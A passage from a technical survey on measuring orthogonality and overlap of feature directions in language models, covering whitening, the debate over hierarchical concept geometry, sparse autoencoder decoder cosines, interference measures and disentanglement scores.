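$$\tilde h = \Sigma^{-1/2}(h - \mu)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A feature direction is already a difference between activation vectors, so centring leaves it alone and whitening turns $a$ into $\Sigma^{-1/2}a$. The cosine between two whitened directions is

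$$\cos_\Sigma(a_1, a_2) = \frac{a_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a_2}{\sqrt{a_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a_1}\,\sqrt{a_2^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}a_2}}$$

This cosine does not depend on the original coordinates. Suppose the activations in the opening example had covariance $I$. After the change of coordinates, their covariance is $DD^{\top}$, and the formula with this matrix again gives a cosine of 0 between $Du$ and $Dv$.

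Whitening also removes the angle between two common estimators, the difference in means and the classifier weights, which were 63° apart in the example from Haufe and colleagues. If we whiten the difference in means as a direction and transform the classifier weights as a readout, by multiplying them by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, the two vectors point in the same direction.

However, the whitened cosine depends on which features occur together in the sample. The formula above is exactly the correlation, across inputs, between the readouts $a_1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ and $a_2^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$. In the earlier example of two orthogonal features with a label correlation of 0.5 and almost no noise, whitening changes the cosine between the differences in means from 0.8 to 0.5, which is the label correlation. It also changes the cosine between the true directions from 0 to −0.5. A whitened cosine of zero therefore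 means that two readouts are uncorrelated on a particular sample, and the cosine can be different on another sample.

### The mean cosine of random pairs

Much of the interest in centring and whitening comes from measurements of input cosines. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh compared activation vectors of randomly chosen words in the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, and found that the average cosine in the upper layers was far above zero, in some cases approaching 1. The mean cosine of random pairs then became a standard measure of anisotropy. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.996 between random sentences in GPT-2.

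The gauge mixes up two properties. If the vectors have similar lengths, the mean cosine is roughly

$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma}$$

so a value of 0.996 mainly reflects a large offset $\mu$ that all inputs share. Centring removes the offset. The variance can still be uneven afterwards, as it is in GPT-2, where Parupudi found 41% of it in a single coordinate. The offset does not affect the cosines between feature directions, but uneven variance does.

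Correcting for anisotropy helps some models and slightly harms others. Parupudi compared 19 text encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs and measured how well the cosine ranked pairs by similarity. In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. Removing the ten directions of greatest variance from these encoders raised the average rank correlation with the correct answers from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten, the same step lowered it by 0.014, because the leading directions contained useful information.

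Measures of concentrated variance were also better than the mean cosine at predicting when other similarity measures would outperform cosine. The share of variance in the largest coordinate correlated at 0.95 with the advantage of the best alternative over cosine, compared with 0.69 for the mean cosine of random pairs. GPT-2 was an extreme case, but the correlation was still 0.91 without it.

Whitening can also change research conclusions. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, studied a test of social bias that compares cosines, such as those between names and pleasant or unpleasant words. They estimated $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text and ran ten versions of the test on seven models. In over 30% of the 70 cases, whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant. It also made some measured biases larger and others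 smaller. The changed results aren't necessarily more accurate, but whitening also improved scores on similarity benchmarks for the most anisotropic models.

### The dispute over hierarchical concepts

The choice of inner product was central to a dispute about how language models represent categories such as "animal" and "mammal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, build on a causal inner product, defined as one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts orthogonal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other, like the language of a text and the sex of its subject. Park and colleagues estimate this inner product by centring and whitening the label vectors of the whole vocabulary. They apply the inverse transformation to the final activation vectors so that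 the model's probabilities stay the same.

They then define what it takes for a vector to represent a concept. Adding the "animal" vector to the final activation must make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal against a bird. It follows that every animal word must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector. If "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would favour dogs over cats. From such requirements they derive several orthogonality relations, including

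$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{mammal}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

The "mammal" vector contains the whole "animal" vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals, so the two vectors are not orthogonal. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, and found the predicted pattern in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3.

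Critics reran the analysis on categories that should not have shown the pattern. Plots for "sadness" and "joy", which are opposites, looked much like those for animals, as did plots for five nonsense categories, each a list of unrelated objects. Label vectors from a random, untrained matrix gave the same geometry. The critics concluded that the orthogonality came from whitening and high dimension, not from anything the models had learned.

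Part of their argument is a simple piece of algebra. Let the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $X$ be $k$ linearly independent vectors, with $k \le d$, and whiten them by their own second-moment matrix, $M = XX^{\top}/k$. If $k < d$, $M$ has no inverse, so one uses the pseudo-inverse $M^{+}$, which inverts it only within the space the vectors span. The dot products between the whitened vectors are then

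$$X^{\top}M^{+}X = k\,X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{+}X = kI$$

The last step holds because $X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{+}X$ is the projection onto the row space of $X$, and with $k$ independent columns that is the whole $k$-dimensional space. All the vectors become exactly orthogonal, whatever they were before. The "cat" and "happy" directions, with a cosine of 0.6, would come out with a cosine of 0. (Subtracting the mean first leaves a cosine of $-1/(k-1)$ between every pair, which is close to zero for large $k$.)

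Real vocabularies are much larger than $d$. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and 2048 dimensions, so its label vectors can't all be orthogonal. The matrix of whitened dot products is $k$ times a projection onto $d$ dimensions, so its squared entries add up to $k^2d$ whatever the model learned. If the whitened vectors have equal lengths, the average squared cosine equals the Welch bound, the lowest possible value, and the typical cosine is 0.022. A small average cosine after whitening is therefore uninformative, but *which* pairs have larger cosines can still reflect what the model learned.

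The relation between "animal" and "mammal" can also hold simply because the mammal words are also animal words. Suppose all word vectors are orthogonal with length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. For any parent category of $M$ words and any child category drawn from them, the dot product of the two averages and the squared length of the parent's average are both $1/M$. Their difference is zero, so the relation holds exactly, even for a child category of "dog" and "sandwich" within a parent category of "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "scientist".

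Park disputed the emotion result but agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines. The critics' plot for opposites had not used an estimated vector for "joy". When Park used one, the cosine between "sadness" and the difference between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.68, so the pair fails the hierarchical test. But the cosine between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.22, so whitening does not make these opposites point in opposite directions. Park and colleagues responded that some contexts make both words more likely, and that one should not expect causally separable concepts to be opposed.

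Park and colleagues also added three comparisons:

| Comparison | Result for child minus parent against parent |
|---|---|
| Real children with randomly chosen parents | Not orthogonal |
| Shuffled label vectors, with child words still included among the parent's | Orthogonal |
| Shuffled label vectors, with the training words split between estimates | Not orthogonal, while the real vectors still are |

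Random parents are a weaker control than they may seem, because they would fail the test even in a meaningless space. With orthogonal word vectors and two unrelated categories of equal size, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference is −0.71. Near-orthogonality in high dimensions therefore can't by itself explain why real parents pass, but the results with shuffled vectors confirm that shared words can.

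The split is the most informative comparison because the real hierarchy passes it and a shuffled one fails. This suggests that mammal words share a component with other animal words, even when the estimates use different samples of words. However, Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, follow Park and colleagues in drawing 70% of each concept's words independently, so many words appear in both the parent's sample and the child's. Samples with no words in common would be a cleaner test.

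Nava and Wyart also offer a simpler explanation for the remaining pattern. Words that are close in the WordNet hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text, and this tendency falls roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They built artificial word vectors from that rule alone, without a language model, and applied the same test. The differences between children and parents were again nearly orthogonal to the parents, and the test again failed with random parents. The geometry in Gemma may therefore be real but have developed for some reason other than letting the model change one concept at a time.

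The definition of a causal inner product guarantees that separable concepts are orthogonal, but not that orthogonal concepts are separable. Whitening also makes most products small, even for meaningless categories. Researchers still use whitened products as evidence of separability. For example, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), a study of how multilingual models represent different languages, treats a near-zero product as a sign that two concepts are approximately separable.

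## Overlap among sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of feature directions at once, so researchers can compare every pair. The cosines between its decoder directions are usually far larger than expected by chance, and there are several competing explanations.

### Decoder cosines compared with chance

Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model. In an early measurement reported in a forum comment, the user jacobcd52 computed the cosines between all features that were active more than once in 10,000 tokens, about 40% of the total. The cosines had a variance of 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. Random directions would have a variance of 0.002 in 500 dimensions. The excess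 remained after jacobcd52 removed the features that were concentrated on a few neurons.

After Joseph Bloom released sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small in 2024, jacobcd52 measured the cosine similarity between each feature and the others. The largest, tenth-largest and hundredth-largest values per feature were all much larger than for random directions, so a few accidental duplicates could not explain them.

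Features in newer autoencoders also overlap more than random directions would. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.55 in a ReLU autoencoder, which penalises the total feature activation, and 0.35 in a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of inputs. The same number of random directions would give about 0.09. In Llama-3-8B, the two averages were 0.52 and 0.33, compared with about 0.07 for random directions.

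All of these figures are for decoder vectors, and encoder vectors can overlap very differently. More than half of the features in Nanda's autoencoder were almost never active. Their encoder vectors were nearly identical (97.5% had a cosine above 0.95 with their mean), but their decoder vectors pointed in many different directions. Among the other features, the median cosine between a feature's own encoder and decoder vectors was 0.5. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports an average of about 0.8 for autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B and a much lower one for Llama-3.1-8B. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues that decoder cosines are the right measure of redundancy, because two features can have similar encoders without similar meanings.

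### Crowding or meaning

One explanation is crowding, the overlap that superposition makes unavoidable. If that were the whole story, it would not matter which features overlapped.

Fitting 65,536 directions into 2,304 dimensions forces very little overlap. The Welch bound puts the minimum root mean square cosine at only 0.02, and randomly chosen directions have nearest neighbours at a cosine of about 0.09, so crowding alone does not require nearest neighbours at 0.35. Uneven use of the dimensions could contribute to the overlap, since random directions confined to about 140 dimensions would also have nearest neighbours at 0.35.

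The other explanation is that features with related meanings have similar directions. Jake Mendel of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2024 that the superposition hypothesis does not account for this kind of structure. Mendel considers an activation space understood if someone else could build an equivalent one from a description of it. Under the superposition hypothesis, that description would consist of a list of the features, when each is active, and the fact that their directions are random and outnumber the dimensions. But language models arrange the days of the week in order on a circle. A space built from the description would have a direction for each day but would not keep the days in order. This argument depends less on the high cosines between the days than on their order, which a shortage of dimensions does not explain.

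Mendel also points to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary often replaces one feature with several more specific ones that lie close together. Two-dimensional maps of feature directions also show clusters of related features, whereas random placement would give a shapeless cloud. A later review of the post argues that adding the correlations between features to the description would not save the hypothesis, because the full set of correlations nearly determines the directions, so adding them means accepting that placement matters.

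Prieto and colleagues later showed how such correlations can arrange features in a circle. In their network trained on word lists from Wikipedia, the months form a circle because January appears with February and December more often than with August. No two months are orthogonal, but a linear decoder recovers them with an $R^2$ of 0.98 (where 1 is perfect). When the researchers gave the network more dimensions, the months became nearly orthogonal and the circle disappeared, while the Roman numerals, another ordered group, still overlapped. The number of dimensions therefore affected how much the features in this network overlapped, while co-occurrence affected which features overlapped. The circle contradicts the superposition hypothesis only if the hypothesis is taken to mean that features are placed arbitrarily.

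Weight decay can make features overlap, as can a lack of dimensions. With 800 dimensions the clusters of related words had weakened, but they reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Storing 10,000 words along separate directions of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about 10,000. Projecting the words onto their 800 leading principal components requires only 800, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours directions that use the correlations in the data.

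Some meaningful arrangements don't come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to predict where one US city lies relative to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. The network learned the cities' coordinates, so its vectors for the cities formed a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions, and to 22% when they removed only those directions. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors because their coordinates are similar. Treating each city as a separate feature would make this similarity look like superposition.

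### Overlap created by the autoencoder

A third explanation attributes the overlap to the autoencoder rather than the network. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the sparsity penalty favors learning common combinations of features. Anthropic's researchers had found separate features for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, among hundreds of similar ones. Suppose the network itself has three orthogonal features of length 1: $t$ for "the", $m$ for mathematics and $p$ for physics. A correct dictionary needs two active features to represent "the" in a mathematical text. If each has activation 1, the total activation is 2. A dictionary with the combined direction $(t + m)/\sqrt{2}$ needs only one active feature, with activation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The combined direction therefore gives a lower penalty whether the penalty counts active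 features or adds up their activations.

The two combined directions then overlap heavily:

$$\frac{t + m}{\sqrt 2} \cdot \frac{t + p}{\sqrt 2} = \frac{t \cdot t}{2} = 0.5$$

Each also has a cosine of 0.71 with $t$. A dictionary could therefore contain many cosines of 0.5 or more even if all the network's features were orthogonal to each other. The extra features also use up capacity, and Till argued that the dictionary could miss rarer features as a result.

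Features that take more than one dimension can also make an autoencoder's directions overlap. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a single circle. Two dimensions can describe the circle, but the autoencoders kept reducing their training loss by covering the circle with more and more directions, each active on a shorter arc. With 24 evenly spaced directions, neighbours are 15° apart and have a cosine of 0.97. In a simulation where one common feature could take up many directions in this way, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only three million features.

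Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real language models. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as angle, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from extra directions.

### Using overlap to choose the number of active features

Decoder cosines can help detect a badly trained dictionary if incorrect features overlap more than correct ones. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses them to check L0, the average number of features active on an input, which the researcher sets directly or through a penalty. Most papers treat L0 as a trade-off in which fewer active features make the result easier to interpret but the reconstruction worse.

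Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that a low L0 also changes which directions the autoencoder learns. If an input contains more features than the autoencoder may use, the autoencoder has to leave some out. It can reduce the resulting error by adding part of a missing feature to a direction that is often active at the same time. In a test with five orthogonal features, of which two were active on average, an autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. When another autoencoder started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, four of its directions moved towards the fifth feature if they were positively correlated with it, and away from it if they were negatively correlated.

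Mixing of this kind raises the cosines. Suppose two directions that should be $f_1$ and $f_2$ each pick up an amount $\varepsilon$ of a third orthogonal feature $f_0$. Then

$$\cos(f_1 + \varepsilon f_0,\; f_2 + \varepsilon f_0) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}, \qquad \cos(f_1 + \varepsilon f_0,\; f_0) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2}}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.3$ these are 0.08 and 0.29. For $\varepsilon = -0.3$ the first is the same and the second changes sign, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs. That average can miss a few near-duplicates, but it suits this purpose because an L0 that is too low affects every direction.

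In a larger test with 50 orthogonal features and a true L0 of 11, the average was lowest when the autoencoder's L0 was also set to 11. Reconstruction error would have led to the wrong choice. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is set below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

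They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, the average cosine began to rise sharply when they lowered L0 to around 200. Autoencoders near that point also did best at sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a labelled concept. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, which suggests that their directions are mixtures. Korznikov and colleagues measured the nearest-neighbour cosines of 0.55 and 0.35 at an L0 of 70, so some of that overlap could also come from such mixing.

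The check is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range, and its lowest point was well inside that range, while probing worked best at the edge. The method also assumes that overlap is a sign of error. That is true in the tests with orthogonal features, but if related features in a network have similar directions, the correct dictionary may not have the smallest average cosine. The agreement with sparse probing is therefore important, because probing doesn't assume orthogonality.

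### Penalising overlap during training

Till proposed adding the cosines to the training loss, so that the autoencoder would have to separate combined features into their parts. This penalty was also meant to test whether the network's own features were far from orthogonal, in which case it should make reconstruction much worse. In a quick experiment reported in the comments, a penalty reduced the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828 on a one-layer model, with about the same number of active features.

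Comparing all pairs at every training step is expensive for a large dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues avoid this in OrtSAE by dividing the features at random into $K$ chunks at each step and comparing them only within their chunk. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|} \sum_{i \in C_k} \Big( \max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i} \cos(a_i, a_j) \Big)^2$$

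where $C_k$ is the set of features in chunk $k$ and $a_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. For each feature, only its closest neighbour in the chunk counts, and squaring makes large overlaps matter most. With 65,536 features in eight chunks, any given pair lands in the same chunk about once every eight steps, which is often enough to push near-duplicates apart over a long training run. With 64 chunks the pairs meet less often, and the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose to 0.20, compared with 0.10 for four chunks. The rest of the training is the same as for BatchTopK.

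The penalty targets two problems. In feature composition, the autoencoder merges independent features, such as "red" and "square", into one feature for red squares. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates in its place. For example, a feature for words starting with E might activate on every such word except "elephant", which has its own feature.

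Korznikov and colleagues compared four kinds of autoencoder, including Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries so that the smaller ones learn general features and the larger ones add specific features. The results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 70, were:

| Autoencoder | Nearest-neighbour cosine | Explained variance | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.549 | 0.784 | 0.527 | 0.371 |
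| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.843 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.811 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.836 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

OrtSAE brought the nearest-neighbour cosine close to 0.09, the value for random directions, and its explained variance was less than one percentage point below BatchTopK's. In layer 12, the researchers' main test, it reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15%. Features from OrtSAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored similarly on an automatic test of how well a language model could describe them.

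The absorption result is the stronger of the two, because the test checks whether features are active on the inputs where they should be. The composition rate is a geometric measure. Korznikov and colleagues train a second, smaller autoencoder to rebuild each decoder direction from four others, and record how much of the variance it explains. Directions that are far apart are harder to rebuild whether or not they mean anything, so a penalty that spreads them out should lower the rate either way. The finding that 9% of OrtSAE's features were unique, compared with 1.5% of BatchTopK's, has the same weakness. A feature counted as unique if its cosine with every feature in the other dictionary was below 0.2, and nearly all random directions would pass that test.

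Lower overlap also didn't always mean less absorption. Matryoshka's features overlapped slightly more than OrtSAE's, yet its absorption rate was less than a sixth as high. Cosine similarity is a useful warning sign of these faults, but it does not rank the methods correctly. One of OrtSAE's aims was to make features easier to change separately, and testing this requires intervening on the model.

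### Effective interference

Decoder cosines give every overlap the same weight, even if the two features are never active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* proposes a measure that includes how the features are used. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, start from the reconstruction $\hat h = \sum_i z_i a_i$, where every direction $a_i$ has length 1 and every activation $z_i$ is zero or positive. Multiplying out its squared length gives

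$$\lVert \hat h \rVert^2 = \sum_i z_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (a_i \cdot a_j)\, z_i z_j$$

The first sum is what the features would contribute if they were all orthogonal. Each term in the second comes from a pair that overlaps and is active on this input. Averaging one such term over all inputs gives the pair's effective interference:

$$I_{ij} = (a_i \cdot a_j)\, \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

The product $z_i z_j$ is zero unless both features are active. Its average is therefore the share of inputs on which both are active, $\pi_{ij}$, times the average product on those inputs, $M_{ij}$. Writing $\rho_{ij}$ for the decoder cosine gives

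$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\, \pi_{ij}\, M_{ij}$$

Three pairs show how far this can depart from the cosine:

| Cosine $\rho$ | Share of inputs with both active $\pi$ | Average product when both are active $M$ | Effective interference $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.0016 |

The pair with a cosine of 0.05 would be at the bottom of a ranking by cosine, but it has 12.5 times as much effective interference as the last pair, whose cosine is eight times as large. No geometric measure can distinguish the two pairs with a cosine of 0.4, although one of them never interferes.

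Costa and Tolooshams call positive terms constructive because they lengthen the reconstruction, and negative terms destructive because they shorten it. The names do not describe the terms' effect on accuracy. The researchers report the positive and negative totals separately because large terms of opposite sign can cancel, leaving a sum over many pairs close to zero.

The measure explains why an autoencoder might separate some features and let others overlap. Suppose there is no bias term and the encoder must use the decoder directions as its probes, an arrangement called tied weights. If two features with cosine $c$ are active with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, the reading of the first is off by the leakage term $c z_2$, which in general disappears only if $c$ is zero. Two features that are never active together never produce this error, so there is no pressure to separate them. Costa and Tolooshams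 prove a version of this for two active features, showing that a small training step moves their directions towards a right angle except in some special cases.

They then trained four families of autoencoder on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 features and an L0 of 40. With tied weights, the average squared cosine over the whole dictionary rose during training, while the average squared effective interference fell from an early peak. Pairs of features that were often strongly active together ended up with cosines near zero or slightly negative. A researcher who tracked only the average squared cosine would have wrongly concluded that interference was increasing.

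Less restricted autoencoders can deal with the error in other ways. A bias can subtract the average value of $c z_2$ on inputs where the first feature is active, and the learned biases closely matched this prediction. An untied encoder, which has its own weights, can read each overlapping feature without interference from the other, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". In the untied autoencoders, pairs that were often active together tended to have positive decoder cosines, but the dot products between one feature's encoder vector and the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero.

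In all four untied families, the sizes of the constructive and destructive interference terms added up to 40–50% of the average squared length of these reconstructions. The net contribution was 15–25%, so the constructive terms were larger. Most public autoencoders have untied encoders, and Costa and Tolooshams found similar patterns in some public autoencoders that other researchers had trained on language models.

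In an extreme case, a feature has an accurate direction but is hardly ever active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an autoencoder can learn a decoder direction that matches a known feature almost exactly, while its encoder nearly always selects other features instead. Cosine similarity would indicate that the feature had been found, but its effective interference with every other feature would be close to zero, and removing it would have almost no effect.

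### Overlap that improves reconstruction

Effective interference does not show whether an overlap is useful. Prieto and colleagues could test this because the features in their network are known words. The network's estimate for word $i$ is

$$\hat z_i = \text{ReLU}\Big( \lVert a_i \rVert^2 z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (a_i \cdot a_j)\, z_j + b_i \Big)$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is in the passage and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is a bias. The sum over the other words is the interference. If it were only noise, the network should reconstruct a word best when that word appears alone.

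By contrast, the network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" by itself, but in 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved the reconstruction. The band members' surnames have directions that overlap with the direction for "Beatles", so each surname in a passage adds to the estimate for "Beatles". When a passage contains such surnames but doesn't mention the band, the negative bias and the ReLU usually keep that estimate at zero.

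The benefit depends on the correlations staying the same. In passages where these words no longer occurred together, the same overlaps would produce errors. Forcing the directions apart would remove that risk, but the network would have to store a rare word without using its context. Not every word relies on this kind of overlap. In a version of the network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU.

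### The dictionary and the network

Prieto and colleagues measured overlaps between the directions that their network used. In a language model those directions are unknown, and decoder cosines describe only the autoencoder's estimates of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested such estimates on artificial activations made from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0. BatchTopK explained 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had a match with a cosine above 0.8. From the overlaps in such a dictionary, one could infer almost nothing about the overlaps between the true features. A TopK autoencoder, which fixes the number of active features for each input separately, recovered 99.9% of the true directions. When some features were much more common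 than others, TopK recovered only 43% and the other three methods 7–9%.

The same researchers also trained restricted autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version the decoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values, and in another they had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with them. These autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model. A dictionary that is nearly orthogonal because its directions are close to random can therefore still do well on standard tests.

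This also weakens the test that Till proposed. Good reconstruction is weak evidence for any particular set of angles between features, so OrtSAE's small loss of explained variance does little to show that the network's features are close to orthogonal. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from many different dictionaries. The restricted autoencoders explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for the fully trained ones, even though their directions had hardly adapted to the network.

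Effective interference also depends on the dictionary. Suppose one autoencoder represents "the" and "mathematical prose" as two features with a cosine of 0.2, and another has a single feature for the combination. When "the" appears in a mathematical text, the measured interference will be nonzero for the first autoencoder and zero for the second, even though the network and its activations are the same. Costa and Tolooshams accept this limit and present their measure as a description of how an autoencoder builds its reconstructions, which may differ from how the network's own features interact.

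## Orthogonality and disentanglement when the true factors are known

Researchers can test whether orthogonal features are also disentangled by using synthetic data, for which they know the true factors. The dSprites dataset, for example, has 737,280 pictures of a simple white shape, one for every combination of shape, size, rotation and position. An autoencoder compresses each picture to a short activation vector, called its code, which researchers can then compare with the factors that produced the picture.

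### Scores that require one factor per coordinate

Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues review the standard scores in *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022). The DCI scores measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. One trains a model to predict each factor from the code and records how important each coordinate is for each prediction. For a linear model, the importance is the size of the weight. With $M$ factors and $d$ coordinates, the disentanglement of coordinate $j$ and the completeness of factor $i$ are

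$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_{ij}\log_M p_{ij}, \qquad C_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} q_{ij}\log_d q_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is factor $i$'s share of coordinate $j$'s total importance, and $q_{ij}$ is coordinate $j$'s share of factor $i$'s total. $D_j$ is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. $C_i$ is 1 if the prediction of the factor uses a single coordinate. The overall disentanglement score gives more weight to the more important coordinates. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

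The mutual information gap, from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), does not need a prediction model. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor $z_i$, the score uses the two coordinates that carry the most information about it:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{I(z_i; h_{\text{best}}) - I(z_i; h_{\text{next}})}{H(z_i)}$$

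Here $H(z_i)$ is the total uncertainty about the factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) estimates these quantities from 10,000 inputs by sorting the values of each coordinate into 20 bins. The number of bins affects the result.

Now suppose the code is simply $h = (z_1, z_2)$, where the two factors are independent, equally spread out and symmetric around zero. All the scores are 1. Rotating the code by 45° gives

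$$h' = \left(\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2},\; \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)$$

A linear model still recovers both factors exactly, so informativeness stays at 1. But each coordinate is now equally important for both factors, so disentanglement and completeness fall to 0. Each factor shares equal information with both coordinates, so the mutual information gap is also 0. The feature directions are still at right angles. Even a rotation of 10° lowers the disentanglement score from 1 to 0.39.

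Overlapping directions can also score higher than orthogonal ones. The "cat" and "happy" directions from earlier, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, have a disentanglement score of 0.36 with a linear model on the raw coordinates, because the first coordinate matters only for "cat". The orthogonal pair at 45° scores 0. This sensitivity to the axes is deliberate. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* presents the gap as a way to enforce alignment with them.

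Some metric failures are unrelated to rotation. Carbonneau and colleagues find that the mutual information gap is 0 when a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, even though no other factor affects those two coordinates. In *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues report a perfect DCI disentanglement score for a code that had lost nine of its ten factors. The remaining factor had its own coordinate, which is all this score measures.

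### Orthogonality in the generated image

Some researchers use orthogonality to identify the correct axes, but they measure it in the generated image rather than in the code. *From Core to Detail* (2026) calls a model geometrically disentangled if changing different coordinates of the code changes the output in orthogonal directions almost everywhere. Rotating the code usually destroys this property, even when it leaves the distribution of generated images the same.

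For example, suppose that a unit step along the first coordinate changes the image by a vector of length 2, and a unit step along the second changes it by a perpendicular vector of length 1. After a 45° rotation of the code, steps along the new coordinates change the image by the sum and the difference of these vectors, divided by $\sqrt 2$. Both have squared length 2.5 and their dot product is 1.5, so their cosine is 0.6. (If the original vectors had equal lengths, the rotation would leave them orthogonal.)

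*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) argues that this kind of orthogonality should be a basic design principle for generative models, though enforcing it efficiently in large models is still an open problem. *From Core to Detail* recommends only a soft constraint, because orthogonality trades off against the accuracy of the generated data. Neither argument applies to cosines between feature directions in activation space, which rotation does not change.

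### From directions to subspaces

A score that ignores the axes needs another way to locate each factor. In *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models*, Geyer, Torcinovich and colleagues (2024) remove dimensions one at a time. For a ten-dimensional code, they train a chain of nine matrices that reduce it to nine dimensions, then eight, and so on down to one. At every step, a neural network predicts the factor from the remaining dimensions. They train the chain and the networks together to keep the prediction errors low, so each matrix learns to discard the direction least useful for predicting the factor. The discarded directions and the last remaining one form a set of perpendicular axes.

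Each axis gets an importance weight according to how much the error rises without it. If $\mathcal{L}_l$ is the error with $l$ dimensions left, $\mathcal{L}_0$ the error from always guessing the factor's average, and $\mathcal{L}_R$ the lowest error reached, the weight is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{l-1} - \mathcal{L}_l}{\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}_R}$$

Suppose the error in predicting a factor is 1 when we guess its average, 0.2 when we use one dimension, and 0 when we use two. The two dimensions then have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the factor's subspace is a plane.

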